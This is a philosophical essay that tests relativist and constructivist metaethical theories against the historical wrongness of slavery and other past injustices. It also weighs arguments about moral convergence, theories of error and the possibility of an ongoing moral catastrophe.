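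Sodoma herself asks whether this is still relativism, since the need for mutual understanding appears to be universal. A more serious difficulty is that people can understand one another well in an unjust society. When a slave lowered his eyes, he and his master both knew why, but after emancipation, former owners wrongly saw freed people's wish for independence as laziness. If mutual understanding were the only standard, abolition might have looked like a step back for some years. Sodoma can reply that the owners had never understood these people and that freedom only exposed this. That is plausible for many owners, but it makes slavery's wrongness depend on misunderstanding, and an owner who understood the people he enslaved still wronged them.

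### Why consensus looks like universal truth

Relativists also have to explain why "slavery was wrong" seems true without any qualification. Part of the explanation may be that almost everybody now agrees with it. *Rational learners and metaethics* (Ayars and Nichols, 2020) reports several experiments in which people used consensus to infer whether a claim is universally true or true only relative to some group. *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds* (Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols) summarises this work as showing that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as universally true if they hear that the vast majority, rather than a bare majority, agree with it.

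Ayars and Nichols think it is reasonable to use the level of agreement as evidence of whether a question has one right answer. If nearly everyone agrees, there may be one right answer that most people have found, but if opinion divides evenly, the two sides may be answering by different standards. Even the people in their final study who rejected universal truth still regarded very unusual views as mistaken.

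Other motives may be involved. Rose and Nichols, in *From Punishment to Universalism*, present evidence that a desire to punish leads people to treat a moral claim as universal. Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, suggest that people do so partly to show that they won't tolerate disagreement. Both motives could easily be present when someone condemns slavery. This research concerns why people think the condemnation is universally true, so it can't show whether it is.

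The inference from consensus is also only as reliable as the consensus itself. In 1958 the same reasoning would have suggested that interracial marriage was universally wrong, although most Americans had grown up with segregation and had not formed their views independently.

Sytsma and colleagues simulated what happens when people learn only from one another. Each of 1,000 simulated people held one of two opinions and was either a universalist or a relativist about the question. Universalists switched sides when at least 70% of the people they had sampled disagreed with them. Relativists kept their opinion unless they became universalists, which took a consensus of 95%. When everyone began as a universalist, the whole population soon agreed, unless it started almost evenly split. When everyone began as a relativist, the population agreed only if one side started with a lead of roughly two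 to one. In further simulations, universalism helped people coordinate but also entrenched inequalities.

The simulated people had no evidence except other people's opinions, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Under the model's rules, a universalist who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have changed sides on learning that 94% of Americans disapproved. A relativist would have kept approving, because 94% is just below the level at which relativists change their minds.

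## How constructivists account for past errors

The simulated people could only count one another's opinions. Constructivists also tie moral truth to human judgment, but to the judgment people would reach through a specified kind of reasoning, whether or not anyone has yet reasoned that way. O'Neill (1998), in *Constructivism in ethics*, distinguishes this from the sociological idea that societies make morality out of their own norms and attitudes. Constructivists in O'Neill's sense try to justify moral principles from very little, such as a modest account of what acting and reasoning involve.

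Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains constructivism with an example from John Rawls. Suppose some friends make a series of fair bets. The result is fair however the money ends up, because its fairness depends only on how they reached it. But if one of them cheated, the result may be unfair even if they all think it is fair. A constructivist can similarly say that if proper reasoning would have rejected slavery, the approval of 80% of a society did not make it right, and neither would the approval of everyone.

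Constructivists can therefore accept the argument from slavery as it applies to actual majorities. They still disagree with realists about the order of explanation. Realists think that people who reason well reject slavery because it is wrong. Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, notes that constructivists typically reverse this order, so that slavery is wrong because people who reason well would reject it. Their account then depends on what counts as reasoning well, and constructivists give very different answers to that question.

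### Scanlon and the objections of the enslaved

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon sets out his test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). People are looking for principles that could be the basis of an informed and unforced agreement among everyone. An act is wrong if it breaks any set of such principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this to slavery:

1. Take a principle that allows one person to own another.
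2. Find the strongest objection anyone has to it. An enslaved woman can say that it lets her owner whip her, sell her children and take her work for life.
3. Find the strongest objection to forbidding slavery. A planter can say that he would lose much of his fortune and have to pay wages.
4. Compare the two. Her objection is far more serious than his, and there is an alternative, paid work, under which nobody has to bear anything as bad as slavery. So she can reasonably reject the principle.

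In this procedure, one person's objection can be enough, so it doesn't matter whether enslaved people were 57% of the population, as in South Carolina, or 5%. Nobody has to have actually made the objection, either. Benson's imaginary Greek, who has learned to think of himself as someone else's equipment, could reasonably reject slavery even though he doesn't.

The test depends heavily on the word "reasonably". White Southerners rejected emancipation so firmly that they fought a war over it. If every refusal counted, hardly any principle would pass, so someone has to judge which objections are good.

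### Korsgaard and the planter's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard, another American philosopher, starts from a single person. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing every human being. For a planter, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. He can step back from his desires and ask whether they give him good reasons to act.
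2. He answers by relying on some description under which he values himself, such as "father" or "gentleman". Korsgaard calls these descriptions practical identities.
3. He needs such identities only because he is a creature who reflects and has to choose. So when he acts on one, he is treating his own humanity, his capacity to reflect and choose, as valuable.
4. The people he owns have the same capacity.
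5. So he must value their humanity too, and he can't do that while he owns them.

The move to step 5 is the hardest. Korsgaard defends it by arguing that reasons are public, meaning that they can't have force for only one person. She imagines a stranger who asks his tormentor how he would like it if someone did that to him. The tormentor can ignore the question, but he can't hear it as mere noise. If he thinks his own humanity would give others a reason to stop tormenting him, he has to admit that the stranger's humanity gives him the same reason to stop. The Germantown settlers asked their fellow Quakers much the same question in 1688.

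If the argument works, slaveholders were mistaken by a standard that applied to them whatever they valued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Korsgaard's example of a Mafioso, whose role gives him loyalties and a code but who can't justify his conduct by principles that hold for everyone. A Southern gentleman who lived by a code of honour and sold children would be in the same position.

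### Street and the coherent slaveholder

Sharon Street doubts that reflection leads everyone to the same morality. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) rejects the usual description of constructivism in terms of procedures and instead describes it in terms of the "practical standpoint", the point of view of someone who already values things. On her theory, a judgment about what a person has reason to do is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. In a passage that Greif quotes, she writes that any mistakes a person makes "will, in the end, be on her own terms".

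People can still be wrong about their reasons in two ways. They can be wrong about the facts. An animal that values only its survival has a reason not to eat a poisonous plant, even if it doesn't know the plant is poisonous. They can also hold a value that conflicts with others they hold more deeply.

*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, gives the example of Beth, who wants to eat the chili in front of her and also wants a long life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and does not know that the chili contains peanuts. Sharon Street would ask which value is more deeply Beth's, judging by how strongly she holds each one and how central it is among her values. If Beth cares more about living, she has conclusive reason to leave the chili.

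Thomas Jefferson believed that all men had a right to liberty, but he kept slaves. On Street's constructivism, if he valued liberty more deeply than his comfort and position, he had conclusive reason to free them, whatever he told himself. If he valued his comfort and position more deeply, the theory gives the opposite answer. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when people's judgments conflict, Street has to deny that they have any reason for any of the available options. An owner who was evenly torn about slavery would then have no reason to free anyone and no reason not to, which is an odd answer to give someone trying to decide what to do.

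A slaveholder might have no such conflict. He might know exactly how much the people he owns suffer, believe nothing false about race, and never have thought that all men were equal. If he also cares about his family's wealth and rank but not about his slaves, then on Street's theory he has no reason to free them.

Street accepts conclusions like this. Her example, taken from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who values other people's suffering above everything else and makes no mistake of fact or logic. She calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics, and thinks this Caligula would have reason to torture people for fun. She offers several considerations to make the conclusion easier to accept.

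Such people are stranger than they first appear. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street also discusses a man, invented by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. She points out that if he starts to care at midnight, when Tuesday arrives, his earlier and later selves are in effect working against each other.

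Fully coherent slaveholders were probably much rarer than slaveholders in general. Real slaveholders insisted that their slaves were content and made it a crime to teach them to read, which suggests that many of them could not comfortably own people without a story about why it was acceptable. But Street's theory doesn't guarantee that there were no fully coherent slaveholders, and most people think that even one would have been wrong.

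Street also separates moral reasons from what a person has most reason to do overall. A reader commenting on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) suggests this might mean that Caligula acts immorally but has no reason to stop. The commenter thinks that only truths about reasons would then depend on anyone's values, and moral truths would not. A constructivist could then say that the slaveholder did wrong, but only by giving up constructivism about right and wrong.

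Finally, Street compares moral commitment to love. A mother knows she would not love her son if she had never met him, but knowing this does not make her love him less. Similarly, someone who hates slavery partly because of their upbringing can hate it wholeheartedly, and on Street's theory they have every reason to fight the slaveholder. Michael Bratman rightly objects that love can move people without having authority over what they ought to do, but Street does not claim any authority over the slaveholder.

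The slaveholder's values also have no authority over the people he owns. According to the seminar handout, if Ann judges that Ben must get to Rome, and a plane is the only way, it may follow from Ann's values that Ben should take a plane, but it doesn't follow that Ben has any reason to. Similarly, an owner's coherent belief that his slaves ought to obey gives them no reason to obey. Their reasons depend on their own values, which gave most of them excellent reasons to escape.

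Greif concludes that Street's theory is a form of individual relativism, and this seems right. The theory gives nearly the same result for the coherent slaveholder as Harman's does for the contented assassin. Greif also objects that the theory doesn't let people evaluate their own distant pasts. John Newton later looked back with horror on his years as a slave ship captain. If that horror came from values the young captain did not have, then on Street's theory it can't show that he had any reason to stop.

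According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street argues in her later work that ethics could be objective if every agent faced a problem to which ethics was the best solution. The problem she proposes is that everyone becomes attached to things and loses them. Drawing on Buddhism, she suggests identifying with a point of view that all conscious beings share and that is not itself vulnerable to loss, which leads to compassion. The slaveholder has this problem too, since he will lose his family and his rank. It is less obvious that he needs her solution, since he could look for comfort in religion or in the thought that his sons will inherit the plantation.

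### Whether the procedure assumes its result

Scanlon and Korsgaard condemn the slaveholder whose values are coherent, but perhaps only because they assumed from the start that everyone counts equally. Rawls stated his assumption openly, writing in a passage Lenman quotes that the people who choose the principles must be "suitably represented as free and equal moral persons". A slaveholder who agrees to represent his slaves in that way has already granted that they are his moral equals, so he can no longer defend enslaving them.

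The result of Scanlon's test depends heavily on whose objections count. If the test included only white people, a principle that allowed them to own Black people, and nobody else, would put no one in the test in danger of slavery. Some would still object because slave labour drove down their wages or because they hated slavery, but no one could raise the objection that decided the original test.

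Rawls thought that a conception of justice is justified by how well it fits "our deeper understanding of ourselves and our aspirations", given a society's history and traditions. He did not claim that he could persuade everyone. But his view again makes justification depend partly on what people happen to agree on, and Stephens understood himself and his traditions differently.

In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Schwartz (1997), in *Relativism, reflective equilibrium, and justice*, points out that people who use this method may discard racist views, but that nothing guarantees they will, because a person can keep any judgment by changing enough of the others. Stephens, for example, kept his support for slavery and changed the principle of equality.

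Scanlon replies that his theory takes some truths about reasons as given. He thinks that right and wrong depend on what people could reasonably reject, but that truths about reasons do not depend on any procedure. One of these truths is that people who can assess reasons and govern their own lives are owed a justification for how others treat them. A slaveholder who leaves his slaves out of the test has overlooked this truth. Scanlon also says the test is not circular, because the objections it compares are about things like pain and the loss of one's children, not about wrongness.

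This is a good answer, but it brings Scanlon close to moral realism on this point. Part of the explanation of why slavery is wrong is that enslaved people are owed a justification, and that is true whether or not anyone would agree to it.

Korsgaard makes the more ambitious claim that equality follows from acting for reasons at all. She compares acting to building a house. A house is for shelter, so a builder who ignores whether the roof keeps out rain is failing at building a house, not just breaking somebody's rule about houses. She thinks a person who acts on principles that others could not share is likewise failing at being an agent.

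Critics reply that Korsgaard has assumed that humanity is valuable. Perhaps nobody could value anything without the capacity to reflect, but a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. A medicine has value only because there is a disease, but nobody has to value the disease. Korsgaard answers that she is describing principles people must follow to act at all, not arguing backwards from valuable things to their conditions.

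It is hard to believe that slaveholders were not really acting, since they planned harvests, wrote constitutions and commanded armies. The philosopher David Enoch has also asked why anyone should mind failing to be an agent in Korsgaard's sense if they could be something very similar without the commitment to morality. Of the three arguments, Korsgaard's would prove the most if it worked, but it is probably the least secure.

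O'Neill tries to assume less. She requires only that the members of a group reason on principles that all of them could follow, and she argues that no group can coherently adopt a principle that destroys the agency of some of its members. Her argument doesn't assume that everyone has equal worth, but it does assume that we know who the members are. Slave owners would have found it hard to exclude the people they enslaved, since they relied on them every day to understand and carry out instructions.

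Street says that she assumes no substantive values, which would be an advantage over her rivals if true. But the seminar handout argues that she needs an assumption too, that a judgment is true for a person *because* it fits the rest of that person's values. Someone can accept that the slaveholder's indifference fits everything else he cares about and still deny that this settles what he has reason to do. If the handout is right, every version of constructivism starts with a claim that a determined opponent could reject.

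### Kitcher and Anderson on working it out together

Other philosophers make correctness depend on a social process. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), describes morality as a kind of technology that people developed because they often failed to respond to one another's needs, which caused conflicts in their groups. On his view, moral progress consists in solving such problems, not in getting closer to truths that already existed. Medicine similarly improves by curing diseases, although nobody has a complete picture of perfect health. Kitcher explains moral truth in terms of progress. On this account, "Slavery is wrong" is true because people would come to accept it by making progress and would keep it through all further progress.

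The account needs a way to tell which problems count. Runaway slaves were a problem for owners, and the Fugitive Slave Law was an attempt to solve it. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher proposes an ideal discussion that includes everyone affected and uses the best available information. The participants take up one another's points of view and look for a solution they can all live with. People who had escaped from slavery could not have lived with the Fugitive Slave Law, so it was not progress.

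Kitcher's inclusive discussion has much the same problem as Scanlon's test, because a slaveholder will ask why the discussion has to include slaves. Kitcher can answer that morality exists to remedy failures to respond to other people, and that excluding slaves is such a failure. But the earliest moral rules presumably applied within small bands, and a slaveholder could say that his slaves were outsiders.

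In her Prindle Institute interview, Anderson said that "morality consists in what we can will together". The word "can" refers to possible rather than actual agreement, though she sounds here as if agreement makes things right. She treats actual opinion as evidence of what is possible. She says that one or two people saying they don't like slavery does not show it is wrong, but hundreds of thousands organising against it is very strong evidence that people can't will it together. She also thinks that people have to try out different arrangements to see whether they can live with them.

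If "can" means only that people can bring themselves to accept something, then white Southerners in 1861 could not join the people they owned in willing emancipation. Anderson would reply, in line with her account of abolition, that power had biased their judgment. But that reply gives some refusals less weight than others, and she needs a standard like Scanlon's "reasonably" to identify which.

### What people could have worked out at the time

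A procedure that rules out slavery only with the help of modern knowledge does not show that people at the time could have known better. The table shows roughly what each procedure would have ruled out with the information then available, assuming that everyone affected counts and that Korsgaard's argument works.

| Past practice or judgment | Scanlon | Korsgaard | Street | Kitcher and Anderson |
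|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek slavery | probably | yes | for few owners | uncertain |
| Atlantic slavery | yes | yes | for owners who deeply valued equality | yes |
| Excluding women from the vote | yes | yes | for many men | probably |
| Disapproval of working wives, 1936 | probably | probably | uncertain | uncertain |
| Bans on interracial marriage | yes | yes | for some supporters | yes |
| Forced sterilisation | yes | for Carrie Buck | for some supporters | yes, if inmates took part |

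Scanlon's test requires an alternative, and free Greeks seem not to have imagined a city without slaves. But they could see an alternative for some work. Citizens and resident foreigners worked beside slaves on the Erechtheum for the same daily wage, so a temple could evidently be built without slaves. It is less clear whether they could see an alternative for the silver mines and large workshops. Even an Athenian who thought the city needed slaves had no comparable reason to think it needed to torture them before they could give evidence.

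On women's suffrage, Scanlon's test gives a clear answer where the Massachusetts referendum did not. A woman who wanted to vote had a strong objection to a law that stopped her, and women who didn't want to vote could choose not to. An inclusive discussion is less certain to reach this answer, because many women might have entered it with adaptive preferences. Kitcher's requirement of good information would help, but information alone does not always change preferences formed by upbringing.

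Working wives are a harder case because, in 1936, a family with no wage could object to another family having two wages. But that objection applies equally to a household where a father and son both had jobs, or to a rich man who worked because he liked it. People at the time could have noticed, without any later discovery, that a principle asking only wives to give up their pay would be hard to justify to those wives.

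Scanlon's test is especially useful against forced sterilisation because he compares objections one person at a time. He does not add up small savings to millions of taxpayers and weigh the total against Carrie Buck's loss of any chance of more children. Her objection would be stronger than any single taxpayer's even if everything Justice Holmes believed about heredity were true.

Korsgaard's argument also protects Carrie Buck, who could obviously reflect and choose, and whose teachers had promoted her every year until her foster parents took her out of school. It is less clear that it protects someone too severely disabled to reflect on their reasons. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could raise objections on behalf of a being who can't assess reasons. In Virginia, a court appointed a guardian to speak for Buck, but the state colony paid for her defence lawyer, who supported sterilisation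 and had helped found the colony.

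## Whether present judgment can convict the past

Relativists and constructivists try to show that their theories condemn slavery, because they assume that slavery was wrong. Step 3 of the argument from slavery relies on the same assumption, and a critic who calls that step circular is asking what justifies it. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, but either wide agreement proves nothing, or slaveholding societies could have used their own agreement to prove that slavery was acceptable.

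Even if this objection is correct, the 94% of Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958 and the 94% who approved of it in 2021 can't both have been right. Someone who sides with the 1958 majority still has to accept that 94% of a country can be wrong.

The conflict between periods shows that a moral consensus among nearly all the members of a society can mislead, though it doesn't show which consensus was wrong. Only majority relativists and assessor relativists can avoid this conclusion, because they deny that the disputed moral question has a single answer.

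### Reasons instead of a count

People who condemn slavery would generally say that owners whipped people and sold their children, that what owners believed about Black people was false, and that Douglass, Equiano and many others described what slavery was like. Few would cite a poll. If approval of slavery rose to 80% next year, these reasons would still hold, because public opinion doesn't change what happened. Only someone who had condemned slavery because most people do would have to change their mind. The Germantown settlers gave their reasons for opposing slavery when there was no consensus against it.

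This answers the critic's first objection, but the critic can raise the same objection to the answer itself. Perhaps people now think that a mother's loss of her children outweighs a planter's loss of his fortune only because they grew up among others who think so. Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) points out that calling a change moral progress requires some moral standard. The critic suspects that this standard is just today's consensus.

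But slaveholders shared much of that standard. They claimed that their slaves were content, which would have been pointless if they thought the suffering of slaves didn't matter. Showing that they were wrong mostly requires facts about that suffering, and the people who suffered are the best witnesses to it.

Condemning an owner who knew the facts and did not care, however, means relying on a moral premise that he rejects. This is not circular, because a premise can be well supported even if someone rejects it. But the critic can fairly ask why a modern reader's sense of what matters should be more reliable than the owner's, when both got it largely from their upbringing.

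### Why so many people were wrong

In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, the philosopher Nicholas Smyth argues that anyone who claims moral knowledge, and admits that many people have believed the opposite, needs a *theory of error*, which explains why those people were mistaken. (This is different from error theory, the view that all moral judgments fail.) For example, if a child thinks that a straight stick is bent, one can explain that the stick is standing in water, which makes straight things look bent, and that the child has not seen enough sticks in water to know this.

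Smyth imagines Suzy, who looks at a stick in an aquarium and judges that it is bent. If 1,000 people with normal sight agree with her and one does not, she has no reason to worry, because even reliable eyesight sometimes fails. If 10,000 disagree, she can no longer defend her belief by saying that she has normal sight, because they have it too. She has to find a difference between her and them that makes her more likely to be right. In the same way, a modern reader can't claim to know that slavery was wrong merely because they have thought about it carefully, since Aristotle did too.

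A theory of error can fail because it applies equally to the people who offer it, or because it explains too few of the errors. Three explanations fit the historical cases well enough to be worth testing:

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | People who profit from a practice approve of it more | Most of the Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage had little to gain from preventing it |
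| False factual beliefs | People change their minds when they learn the facts | States went on sterilising people for decades after neurologists criticised the science |
| Exclusion of the victims | Opinion changes once the victims get a hearing | Most women shared the disapproval of working wives in 1936 |

Smyth accepts that self-interest explains much of past moral belief, but he doubts that this distinguishes it from present moral belief. He cites the political theorist Judith Shklar, who described liberalism as a response by the lower and middle classes to the threat of authoritarian terror. If she is right, belief in equality also served the interests of the people who held it.

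Self-interest can distort modern moral beliefs too, but people can have a stake in one question and not in another. A South Carolina planter who condemned slavery in 1850 stood to lose most of his wealth, while a modern reader loses nothing by condemning it. The reader may enjoy feeling superior to the planter, but that is a much weaker motive. The reader's position is more like the planter's when the question is who made their clothes or what happened to the animal on their plate.

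Smyth is more sceptical about false factual beliefs. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse traces much sexism to mistakes about how well women can reason. Smyth compares this to the claim that we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. Most people who say this would still want to exterminate cockroaches if they learned that the insects were harmless, because their real motive is disgust and they found the justification afterwards. He adds that no society looked for complex psychological justifications for its hostility to other groups before the eighteenth century. Aristotle's claim that natural slaves lack reason looks like a much earlier example, so Smyth probably overstates the history. But he is right that a false belief can be an excuse for a practice rather than its cause, and that it is hard to tell which from what people wrote.

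He also rejects the idea that people in the past were simply less consistent. Many societies thought it mattered morally whether someone came from nearby, so they could ignore the suffering of strangers without contradicting themselves. The British philosopher W. D. Ross said that earlier generations lacked "moral maturity", but this doesn't help unless one can explain what moral maturity is apart from having the right beliefs.

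Smyth doesn't discuss the exclusion of victims, which may best explain the error about slavery. Slaveholders made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, while modern readers can buy Douglass's autobiography. This difference in evidence fits Anderson's account of how power biases moral judgment. Together with self-interest, it explains reasonably well why so many free people were wrong about slavery and why people now are less likely to be. It explains the American majority of 1958 much less well, but different errors can have different causes.

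### Huemer's argument from convergence

Michael Huemer thinks the direction of moral change is evidence about who was right. In *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (Huemer, 2015), he argues that societies have been converging for centuries on liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half are now, and slavery is illegal everywhere.

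Huemer thinks that rival explanations fail. Genes change too slowly to explain reforms such as the end of American segregation in the 1960s. Explaining each reform separately, for instance by saying that Lincoln freed slaves to help win a war, would make it a coincidence that every other country also abolished slavery, and that torture and the exclusion of women from voting lost support over roughly the same period. Huemer concludes that moral realism explains the pattern best, because people are slowly discovering that liberal values are correct. Cofnas describes this as reversing the argument from disagreement. Huemer reasons that if moral disagreement is evidence against realism, growing agreement should be evidence for it.

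He also says that people make these discoveries gradually. At any time, some people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. They rarely get far ahead of everyone else, but their small advances add up over centuries. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once his readers had accepted religious tolerance, later reformers could defend atheists too.

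Huemer thinks that someone who learned from their culture that slavery is wrong can know it, provided that the culture reached this belief reliably. This is his answer to the critic who says that modern readers condemn slavery only because of their upbringing. He compares the case to his belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He believes this because experts in his society say so, though he could not explain how they worked it out, and people who trusted the experts of most earlier societies got the wrong answer. He says he still *knows* the Earth's age because the experts he trusts used a reliable method.

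But a geologist can explain how to date rocks to someone who has no idea how old the Earth is, whereas it is harder to show that moral reformers were less biased without assuming that their conclusions were right. Huemer's best evidence is that liberal values oppose biases we would expect people to have, such as favouring their own group. This gives his view some independent support, but not much, because a belief can oppose a bias and still be false. For example, the belief that people should care more about strangers' children than about their own opposes a very strong bias.

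### Other reasons why opinions converge

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes Huemer lists are not independent of one another. Campaigners against slavery and campaigners for women's rights borrowed each other's language of rights. Countries also copied, persuaded and sometimes forced one another. Governments negotiated the 1948 declaration of human rights together at the United Nations, after a war that had affected most of them. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries, but if many of them were following the others, they do not provide 49 independent pieces of evidence.

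Hopster also thinks that these countries changed in similar ways because they all grew richer, industrialised and traded more. He draws on Nigel Pleasants, who argues that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative to slavery. This helps explain why abolition came when it did. The timing is a problem for Huemer, because people had known the arguments against slavery long before the nineteenth century. People also dislike inconsistency, so once one group has won a right, others can argue that they should have it too. None of these explanations requires moral realism to be true.

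In a related reply, *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson argues that rising wealth explains changes in values better than moral learning does. He also doubts that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago, so he calls the pattern "change, not convergence". *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares changes in morality to changes in fashion. Rich people once wore ornate clothes to show their wealth. When industry made such clothes cheap, they stopped impressing people and plainer ones came into fashion, so fashion moved in one direction even though nobody had discovered that plain clothes are objectively correct.

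Hopster's objection about independence seriously weakens Huemer's argument. His points about wealth and industry weaken it less, because such economic causes may have helped people to see a truth. The telescope helped astronomers agree about Jupiter's moons, which existed before anyone saw them. Wage labour might similarly have made it easier to see that slavery was wrong, by removing the excuse that nobody could do without it. Hopster would answer that the moons help to explain what astronomers saw, while historians can explain abolition without mentioning moral truths. If so, the convergence is evidence for neither realism nor the constitutive view. Hopster argues against mind-independent moral truths without claiming that majorities are always right.

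In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan lists ways people can come to agree without good reasons. A skilled speaker can win with a bad argument. In a 1930s experiment, people in a dark room gave very different estimates of how a spot of light was moving, but their estimates converged once they had to give them in front of a group. Rulers can also give people a financial reason to agree. From the seventh century, Muslim states taxed non-Muslims, which encouraged them to convert, and the converts' descendants grew up with the new beliefs. Sometimes people just need to agree on something, as when a football team needs shirts of the same colour but doesn't much care which colour.

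Hassan thinks scientists are better protected against human failings because they usually agree on what evidence would settle a dispute, and because they gain by making new discoveries. People have no comparable agreement on how to settle moral disputes. He concludes that a realist has to show from the historical record that people changed their minds because of good arguments.

Hassan goes too far in saying that the mere possibility of other explanations defeats the realist, since a possible explanation may still be a poor one. But his demand for the history behind a consensus is reasonable, and it applies whichever side the consensus favours. Southern legislatures punished people who circulated abolitionist writings, so the agreement among white Southerners in 1860 is weak evidence for slavery. Today, anyone who defended slavery in public would lose friends and probably a job. Some of the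 present agreement may therefore come from fear or habit, and its size adds little to the case against slavery, which must rest almost entirely on the reasons slavery is wrong.

### Smyth's history of emancipatory values

In a later article, *A genealogy of emancipatory values* (Smyth, 2020), Smyth tries to supply the kind of history he thinks is missing. He complains that neither Huemer nor Hopster uses the social historians who have written most about the subject. *Emancipatory values* call for freeing people from domination. He contrasts them with *natural order values*, which put some people at the bottom of society because of their supposedly inferior nature, as Aristotle did.

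Smyth rules out arguing that this history was progress because it led to the right values, since a slave owner could defend his own values in the same way. He wants signs of progress that someone who doesn't yet hold emancipatory values could recognise. Medicine has such signs, because someone who doesn't accept the germ theory of disease can still see that people live longer.

He thinks that three changes made emancipatory values possible in Europe from about the sixteenth century:

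- People paid more attention to their inner lives. Eighteenth-century readers wept over novels, and one French officer wrote to Rousseau that *Julie* had driven him "crazy".
- They had more money, tools and knowledge. Of roughly 300,000 peasants who joined the German revolt of 1524–25, the authorities killed about 100,000. In 1848, exile was the worst that most German and Austrian rebels suffered.
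- They could travel and organise. Working women in northern England could take a train to London and join the suffrage movement.

Severe oppression then set off the change. Plantation slavery, religious massacres and later the world wars drove people to look for a way to defend themselves, and they found one in emancipatory values. On this account, self-interest does not always distort moral judgment, because the anger of people defending themselves helped to produce these values.

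Smyth argues from this history that natural order values do best where most people are poor, isolated and unable to express what they think and feel. No other kind of knowledge does better under those conditions. Nobody expects mathematics, for example, to improve when people are hungry and cannot talk to one another. So if natural order values were correct, it would be strange for them to depend on keeping people in this state.

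This is a better answer to the circularity objection than Huemer's, because someone can accept, before deciding whether slavery is wrong, that thinking and talking freely help people to learn. It still has exceptions. Eugenics spread in rich, literate countries with good railways, and many universities taught it. Smyth could reply that the people whom states sterilised were poor and shut away in institutions, but most supporters of sterilisation were not. A believer in natural hierarchy might also say that only the best minds need freedom to think. Smyth claims only that emancipatory values arose in better conditions than their rivals did. That gives some reason to prefer the modern judgment of slavery to the older one, but it doesn't imply that all modern values are correct.

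### An ongoing moral catastrophe

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams gives two arguments that Americans and other liberal Westerners are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale for which many members of a society share responsibility.

The first argument is inductive. Nearly every other society has done terrible things that its members thought were acceptable. The Romans were proud of abolishing human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took segregation for granted. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got *nearly* everything right, and his generation's parents did not.

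The second argument adds up small chances of error. A society might be wrong about which beings matter morally, how severely to punish criminals, how much it owes the poor abroad or what it owes to future people. Suppose that there are *n* such questions, that each has a chance *p* of hiding a catastrophe, and that the chances are independent. Then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

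Williams uses 15 questions and 95% confidence on each. The chance of being right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Chance of error on each question | 5 questions | 15 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |

Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the chances are higher than 5%. But some of his candidates deserve a much lower chance. One is that over 800,000 American couples a year break a solemn promise by divorcing, which few people would call a catastrophe on the scale of slavery. The errors also may not be independent. The chance of a catastrophe is only 5% if a single bias would cause all 15 errors or none, but 75% if no two of them could occur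 together. Williams points out that some do exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

A majority relativist can reject both arguments, because on that theory the majority can't be mistaken. Williams assumes moral realism and writes for other realists, but a constructivist who thinks that actual majorities can misjudge what good reasoning would support has the same reason to worry. Williams also considers the view that innocent mistakes are never wrong. He replies that a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world still did something terrible, and that his sincerity might reduce the punishment he deserved but didn't make his actions less wrong.

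In his induction, Williams uses modern values to count the errors of the past, and then concludes that modern values are probably mistaken too. He can do both without undermining his argument, just as an author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere. And if modern people are wrong to condemn slavery, segregation and torture, then the present consensus already contains the kind of serious error he predicts.

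A more promising objection is that the present is different from the past. If Huemer is right that moral beliefs improve over time, Rome's errors are a poor guide to how many remain today. Smyth's history supports this to some extent, since more people can now read, travel and object. But Huemer expects further progress, and people a century ago could also have said, correctly, that they were better informed than the Romans, even though many of them supported forced sterilisation.

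Neither argument shows which belief is wrong. If someone learned for certain that at least one of Williams's 15 beliefs was catastrophically wrong, the chance that any particular one was wrong would rise from 5% to 0.05 ÷ 0.54, or about 9%, so each belief would still be more than 90% likely to be right. The induction alone therefore can't justify bringing back slavery or condemning meat, because either conclusion needs reasons that bear on the practice itself.

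Past atrocities may hint at where to look for present ones. Many involved people whose interests the majority ignored, and animals are an obvious group to consider next. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Williams's paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, restates his case, and its writer thinks that factory farming is one such catastrophe. Huemer, however, warns against treating the neglect of excluded groups as the only pattern. Gentlemen who fought duels were full members of society, which was why others expected them to defend their honour.

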